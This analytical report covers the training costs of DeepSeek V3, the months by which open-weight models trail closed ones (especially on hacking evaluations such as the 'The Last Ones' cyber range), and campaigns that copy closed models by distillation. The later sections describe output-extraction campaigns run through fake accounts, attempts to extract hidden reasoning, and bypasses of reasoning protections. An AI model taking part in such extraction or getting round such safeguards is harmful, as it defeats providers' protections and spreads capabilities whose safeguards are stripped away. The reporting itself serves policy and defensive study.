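In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that it described as comparable to the leading closed models. DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost about $5.6 million, and many people took this as proof that frontier AI had become cheap.

In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours. The chips were 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules.

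The figure is therefore an estimate of the rent for one successful run. The report says it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. At an assumed price of $25,000 per H800, used only for illustration, the cluster would cost about $51 million, nine times the advertised figure.

The $5.6 million figure greatly understates what DeepSeek spent to become able to build V3. It is closer to what an imitator would have to spend, because DeepSeek published its methods and an imitator could skip many of the failed experiments. But the imitator would still need engineers who can run a large cluster, and either 2,048 suitable chips or someone willing to rent them out.

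V3 does not show a sudden jump in efficiency. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. With a *g* of 3, the compute needed would have fallen from 10²⁵ to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over those 21 months. DeepSeek used about twice that amount, so even one of the lower estimates of progress can account for its result.

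DeepSeek's numbers also show roughly what the table means in practice. At the same speed and rental price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million and take DeepSeek's cluster four and a half years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $1.6 million and take 17 days. A modest start-up could pay for the smaller run, but almost no group could carry out the larger one without the backing of a state or a large company.

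### Why the leaders stay ahead

Because of the performance effect, falling costs help leaders as well as followers. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor in compute, a smaller company and an individual. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to reach a new capability, and for a while nobody else has it. The smaller company follows, then the individual, by which time the large investor has moved on to something better.

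That example holds everyone's spending constant, but the leaders have kept raising theirs, which widens the gap. Suppose that *g* is 6 and that a follower can afford 10²⁴ FLOP. The follower matches today's 10²⁶ model after 31 months. If the leader has meanwhile increased its compute by 4.1 times a year, it is training with about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about 3,800 times the follower's compute, up from 100 times. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger training runs, and only the rest to better algorithms.

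Leaders may also have a higher *g* than everyone else. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, and probably pay less to use them than outside customers do.

The leader's progress does not delay a group that wants one particular dangerous capability, but it affects what happens after the group gets it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use the time before others gain the capability to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work as well in biology, since even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a slightly worse model had helped design.

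Some dangerous capabilities may never have a compute barrier. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which would cost about $160 at the speed and price in DeepSeek's report. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

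## How far do open-weight models trail the frontier?

Falling training costs help other developers catch up with the leaders. The lag between the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and the best open-weight models shows how long a capability takes to reach the public. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put this lag at three to eight months.

### Counting the months

Researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. The result depends on what counts as a match, even when everyone agrees on the scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined measure of results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore trails by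 more than eight months if GPT-5 is close enough to count as a match, but by only five months if the closed model must score at least as high.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability, because the same number of months covers a larger difference when the leading models improve faster. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated lags from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model that was 3.4 months older, but it scored 51 while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

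### Epoch AI's estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index, since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points) for the first five months of that year.

For each day in the period, the researchers found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To test significance, they repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the other model in at least 5% of the samples.

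That rule favors open-weight models, because one that is probably worse can still count as equal. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the estimated lag rose from four months to six. The increase from three months to four between the two studies is smaller than that, so it does not establish that the lag is growing.

Older comparisons suggest that open-weight models used to be further behind. On the WeirdML benchmark, they took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek-R1, the first capable open-weight reasoning model, appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes the gap narrowing over two years, to between four and eight months.

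Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may understate the gap. Open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. And the leading companies do not always release their best models, so a capability can exist inside a company for some time before it shows up in the index.

### How the choice of tests changes the result

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a lag twice as long as Epoch AI's estimate. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on a set of benchmarks the agency had fixed in advance. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier.

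CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, question *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability of a correct answer is

*pᵢⱼ* = *σ*(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and puts the abilities on a points scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, got 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds.

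CAISI's estimate of the gap differs from Epoch AI's partly because CAISI counts back to GPT-5's release rather than to the date when a better model replaced it. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because a weaker model looks as good as a stronger one on tests that nearly every strong model passes. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a high-school mathematics contest and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in ability, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

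The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests can overstate the gap, because people who test Chinese models often rent them from outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured copy can perform worse than the original. CAISI avoided this problem by running the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. Its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by eight months is therefore better evidence about that model than DeepSeek's figure of two months.

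In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted claims that the lag had nearly disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited its coding results and its high position in a general ranking of text models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Kimi K3 did much worse in government hacking tests.

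### The lag in cyber capabilities

The most detailed study of a single dangerous capability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 tasks that each tested a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. It also ran them on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

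AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The table compares these results with the others for the same two models.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
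| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
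| GLM-5.2 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the range falls outside AISI's headline figure. The model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

Both open-weight models were further behind on the range than on the narrow tasks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in his newsletter that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise (Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*). He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since Anthropic sells closed models. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

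AISI warns that its results cover only cyber capabilities and cannot be used to draw conclusions about others. A government worried about biological weapons therefore cannot assume that it has four to seven months before open-weight models catch up. AISI also says the results cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

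Later estimates are near the upper end of AISI's range. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, trailed closed models by six to seven months. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, another study rated hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals and found that the earlier GLM-5 trailed by 5.7 months. The lag was also about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

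### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". Anthropic gave a consortium of Western companies access for defensive use, as Baptista and Chen describe, rather than putting the model on general sale. This makes Mythos Preview a useful test of whether a developer can keep a capability scarce by restricting its own model.

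The restriction achieved very little against other leading developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it became the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations. By the summer, four closed models that anyone could buy access to had completed "The Last Ones", and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. The testers had switched off some of the public versions' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not have got the same results.

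Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete the range, about three months after Mythos Preview. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

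One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. AISI estimated that a full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price would deter few people. But the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, whereas on a well-guarded network a failed first attempt could end the attack.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it scored 32%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's earlier test. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found a clear improvement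 over GLM-5.2 but no verified success on the hardest set of problems.

Z.ai narrowed the gap again in August with GLM-5.3, which it says more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. The company published the weights after two weeks of safety testing with selected partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If the six-to-seven-month lag that Lee and Barry found still applied in August, GLM-5.3 is at the level of closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. An open-weight model has unreliably repeated the feat that set Mythos Preview apart in April, but none of these evaluations shows an open-weight model matching it in every area.

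A model can be dangerous without matching Mythos Preview. When a browser's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes in Firefox into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and would have required only one click from the victim.

The closed models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both models had beaten a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled.

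### The longer lag for home computers

A person who doesn't rent hardware has to wait for a model small enough to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

A more recent example fits that estimate. Epoch AI's data for the May 2026 study include Qwen 3.5 Flash, a service that the Chinese company Alibaba launched in February 2026. It runs a model with 35 billion parameters, which takes up 17.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on an expensive gaming graphics card. The model scores 144.9 on the index, a score that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier, in April 2025. The confidence interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141 to 151, so the true lag could be several months longer or shorter. These are general scores, and a small model could be further behind at hacking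 or biology than they suggest.

### What keeps the lag short

Developers of open-weight models can match earlier frontier models with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵. CAISI found the two models about equally capable, so the compute needed to reach that level fell nearly sevenfold in eight and a half months. At that pace, it would fall by a factor of about 15 in a year, close to MIRI's median estimate of 16. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

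A developer can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive part of its training. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3* uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the stages after pre-training. Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company had expected. A government that watches only for large new pre-training runs would have missed that improvement.

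Distillation may also explain some of the catching up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason Kimi K3 does much better at some tasks than at others.

### Whether a steady lag means that control is futile

Critics of restrictions point to how soon open-weight models follow closed ones. A Lawfare article on the limits on Mythos concedes that an earlier Kimi model was less capable than its closed rivals but says "these free and open models are getting better, and quickly". However, open-weight developers may stay close behind because they depend on the leading developers' outputs and ideas, in which case the leaders could slow them down by sharing less.

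A steady lag on its own cannot settle this, because it would also arise without any copying of outputs. Suppose that a follower always has a share *s* of the leader's compute and equally good methods. If the leader's compute grows by a factor *m* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *g*, the lag in years is

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*m* × *g*)

If training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite, and *g* is 6, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute stays six months behind indefinitely, which is close to the measured lag. A follower with a twentieth would stay eleven months behind.

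Restricting access to Mythos Preview might have helped distinguish between the two explanations. If open-weight developers depend on copying outputs, their progress should have stalled once they could not query the best model. Their models did remain less capable than Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 went on sale within weeks, which gave them a strong substitute to learn from. A better test would require all the leading companies to withhold their best models at the same time.

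What governments should do depends on which explanation is right. If followers depend on the leaders' outputs, restricting access to closed models would lengthen the lag, but if they mostly rely on their own compute, chip controls would do more. Neither policy has yet produced the year or two of delay that many advocates of nonproliferation want. AISI regards the present lag, which is roughly half a year for hacking, as time for defenders to prepare, much like Toner's adaptation buffer.

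## Can API-only access prevent copying by distillation?

Customers with API-only access receive a model's answers but not its weights, and a competitor can train its own model on those answers. By late 2026, closed developers had tried hard enough to prevent this that their efforts give some indication of whether guarding the answers slows trailing competitors.

### How one model learns from another

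Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. To write text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picks one. In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

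*L* = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the teacher gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two lists agree. Suppose the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 8% of the time. The student then learns the right answer and also which wrong answer is the most tempting. (Hinton and his colleagues also flattened both lists during training, so that unlikely options would count for more.)

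This method needs the full list of probabilities and is simplest when both models use the same vocabulary. A developer can block it by returning only text, but the text still carries much of the same information. When the student trains on an answer that the teacher generated, its loss at each position is −log *q*(*y*), where *y* is the token the teacher sampled. The teacher samples each token *v* with probability *p*(*v*), so over many samples the average loss is −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*), the same as before. Hiding the probabilities makes the training signal noisier, so the copier has to collect more answers to compensate.

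To copy a model from its text outputs, a developer writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, collects the model's answers and filters out the bad ones, for example by running the code or checking the final number in a math problem. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers. The developer has to pay for many queries, and its own model must already be good enough to learn from the answers.

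A developer can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a problem many times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that this is worthwhile when the attempts are hard to judge: checking a sum takes little ability, but only a very capable model can judge whether someone has translated a whole program into another programming language with every feature intact. Because the student learns from its own attempts rather than by imitating the teacher, it could in principle overtake the teacher at tasks that are easier to judge than to do. However, the student needs access to the teacher throughout training. A provider can end the grading by closing the account, but it cannot take back answers that the copier has already saved.

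### Which abilities transfer

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gave early reason to doubt that copying a model from its text outputs works well. The researchers trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate OpenAI's ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the copies' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that imitation had closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data, so the researchers advised open developers to focus on improving their base models.

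Distillation became more effective with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of the smaller models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's solutions. A few weeks later, *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) reported that training another Qwen model on only 1,000 worked examples from a Google model raised its score on the same contest from 27% to 50%.

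The thousand examples presumably taught the model to use mathematics it had learned in pre-training, since so few examples cannot teach much mathematics. This fits the 2023 finding that the base model matters most. The newer base models had more knowledge to draw on, and worked solutions show a student model each step instead of only the result. But DeepSeek was copying from its own model, whose reasoning it could read in full. Outside customers of a closed model usually see much less of its reasoning.

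Distillation works best for skills that consist of visible steps, such as mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Broad factual knowledge transfers badly because no set of prompts covers it all. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation would produce this pattern, but CNAS concedes that the same pattern would appear if developers with limited resources focused on commercially useful skills.

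A distilled model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it copies, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company also claims that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic cites its own research for this claim without giving details, and it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. If the claim is right, a provider cannot prevent these capabilities from being copied just by refusing questions about them.

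### What the American developers have disclosed

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell access to in China. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name who was responsible.

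The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told two senators in a letter that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. In September, Anthropic published much larger counts, totaling about 190 million exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 | Main uses, according to Anthropic |
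|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million (May to July) | Worked reasoning for its Qwen models; help with AI research |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) | Tool use, coding and worked reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | Grading answers; worked reasoning |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Coding and tool use |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | Cleaning up copied reasoning; grading |
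| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | Turning its own users' sessions into training data |

These counts include exchanges that may not have been used for training. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The counts also omit transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought from data vendors. Anthropic gives no figure for those. Because developers can forward requests this way, anyone who tests a model through its developer's own service cannot be sure which model is answering. Testers can be sure if they run the downloaded weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

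Anthropic's evidence consists mostly of records only it can see. In February it cited matching IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had noticed the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against the company's published product plans. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the Alibaba accounts all shared one fixed prompt, which tied them to a single operation.

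This is detailed enough to be credible, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long campaigned for chip export controls, which it says these findings support. Other sources provide some support. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers that they said had been systematically mining American models since 2024. *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, an article on the Ukrainian news site GSMinfo, mentions a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese scientific papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, which concluded that Chinese models were learning from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. That evidence comes from Chinese documents, so it does not depend on an American company's private records.

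### Did Moonshot copy Fable to build Kimi K3?

The most prominent accusation of distillation is also one of the least certain. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He also alleged that the company had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

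Moonshot denies that distillation explains the model's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

Anthropic's findings only partly support Kratsios. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of copying Claude between May and July, when Moonshot would have been finishing Kimi K3. But it describes the campaigns as aimed at Opus, a less capable class of model than Fable, and the vast majority of Moonshot's forwarded requests went to Opus in the ten-day period the report covers in detail. Anthropic had also switched off Fable 5 for all customers after the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June, five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot could still have copied Fable before or after the interruption, and the government may have evidence it has not published. On the public evidence, Moonshot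 probably trained on Claude's outputs, but the case that it copied Fable in particular is weak.

OpenAI's evidence on Kimi K3 is weaker still. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, starting in the first week of July. The attempts peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and OpenAI had stopped them by 28 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved was working together, and said many of the attempts may have failed. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* adds that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts.

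The requests peaked more than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so those at the peak cannot have helped train that version, though they might have been meant for a later one. When reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in July whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, he said it was "too early" to tell.

### How much of a follower's ability can copying explain?

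Outsiders cannot directly measure how much copied data improves a Chinese model, because nobody outside the companies has the model or the data. CNAS points out that a clean test would require training the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, estimated that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens each. If the later exchanges were as long, 190 million of them would contain about 1.8 to 4.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba would have roughly four-fifths of those. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so all five companies' exchanges together would not be enough to replace one pre-training run. But they are far more than a developer needs for post-training.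 Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 6.4 billion tokens.

CNAS overstates this comparison. It argues that, even divided among the three companies named in February, the copied text would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, and the shares were far from equal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. The February disclosure is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek owed its success to Claude. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July are more serious.

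CNAS also reasons that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not use distillation unless it benefited them. This is sensible, but copying costs so little compared with a large training run that even a modest benefit would make it worthwhile. Stronger evidence comes from Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, whom CNAS quotes as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

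Distillation probably contributes most to gains that depend heavily on post-training, such as GLM-5.3's gains in hacking. Anthropic reports that before the release, Z.ai's researchers built hacking challenges from public records of software flaws, used another American company's best model to solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. If that account is accurate, distillation could explain a large part of the gain in an ability that governments particularly want to contain. Kimi K3, by contrast, is so large that Moonshot needed an enormous pre-training run to produce it, no matter how many of Claude's answers the company collected.

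The lag formula from the previous section can turn this into months. Suppose that copying is worth as much to a follower as having *k* times its actual compute. Taking it away would then lengthen the lag, in years, by

Δ*t* = ln *k* / ln(*m* × *g*)

With the same values as before (*m* = 4.1 and *g* = 6), copying shortens a follower's lag by 2.6 months if *k* is 2 and by 6 months if *k* is 5. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a *k* of 2 would have the same lag as one with a fifth of the leader's compute and no copying.

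No published experiment has measured *k* for a frontier-size model. A value between 2 and 5 is only a guess, but it would fit both the large gains in small experiments and the fact that followers still do their own pre-training. Even if *k* were 5, stopping all distillation would add only about half a year to the lag.

### What the defences cost honest users

Developers protect a model's reasoning first, since it is the most useful thing to copy. OpenAI encrypts it, and Claude now gives customers a summary. In July, outside security researchers found weaknesses in these protections at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from following how the model reached a doubtful answer.

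Providers also check who their customers are. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers exploited these most. But these programmes are meant to give students, researchers and small companies easy access, and the extra checks make access harder for them. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) described this trade-off between preventing misuse and making a product easy to use.

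A single request rarely reveals copying, so Anthropic looks for large numbers of accounts that send similar prompts about the same narrow skill. It then tries to link them to one organisation and ban them together. According to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to watch for users who grade its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of training data. Such monitoring reduces privacy, because employees may read customers' work. Some honest businesses will also look suspicious because they send thousands of similar documents for analysis. Anthropic's descriptions of these defences do not include the number of customers it has banned by mistake.

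This kind of detection works better against campaigns that make millions of requests than against someone who wants a few hundred examples in one dangerous subject. Stopping the smaller attempts depends mostly on safeguards that refuse harmful requests.

A provider can also alter its model's answers to make them worse training material. Anthropic said in February that it was developing such measures and wanted to avoid making Claude worse for legitimate customers. Doing both will be hard because a student model learns from the same correct code and clear explanations that customers pay for. Changes that leave the answers useful are likely to leave much of their training value intact. Anthropic has gone further with the model's reasoning, restricting how new API customers can edit earlier parts of some conversations. The restriction also affects honest developers.

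Cloud companies complicate this because they sell the same models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the developer, so Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Stout argues that an API's owner is best placed to stop large-scale copying because it sees accounts, payments and query patterns long before a regulator could. That is true of a developer's own service, but on a cloud platform, Amazon, Google or Microsoft sees this information instead. The cloud company has less to lose if a particular developer's lead disappears, and it would have to weaken a privacy promise to share what it sees.

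### Telling misuse from ordinary distillation

A ban on distillation would disrupt many ordinary uses of the technique. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do the same with its models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, asks policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic, also oppose restrictions on open weights. They describe distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want targeted legal and commercial rules to deal with them.

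The distinction is sound, because the disclosed campaigns stand out for their fake accounts and stolen payment details, not their training method. But the letter does not explain which efforts count as unlawful. Fraud clearly does, but it is much less clear whether a customer who pays under its real name and trains a competing model in breach of contract has also broken any law. Just Security notes that it is unsettled whether model outputs can be trade secrets, and that prosecutors could hardly enforce an indictment against someone in China. It recommends export restrictions on the companies first and financial sanctions later, arguing that technical defences leave the companies with almost nothing to lose.

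### Are the safeguards slowing anyone down?

The best evidence so far comes from a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had started to distil models from Google and Meta because it had become so difficult to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

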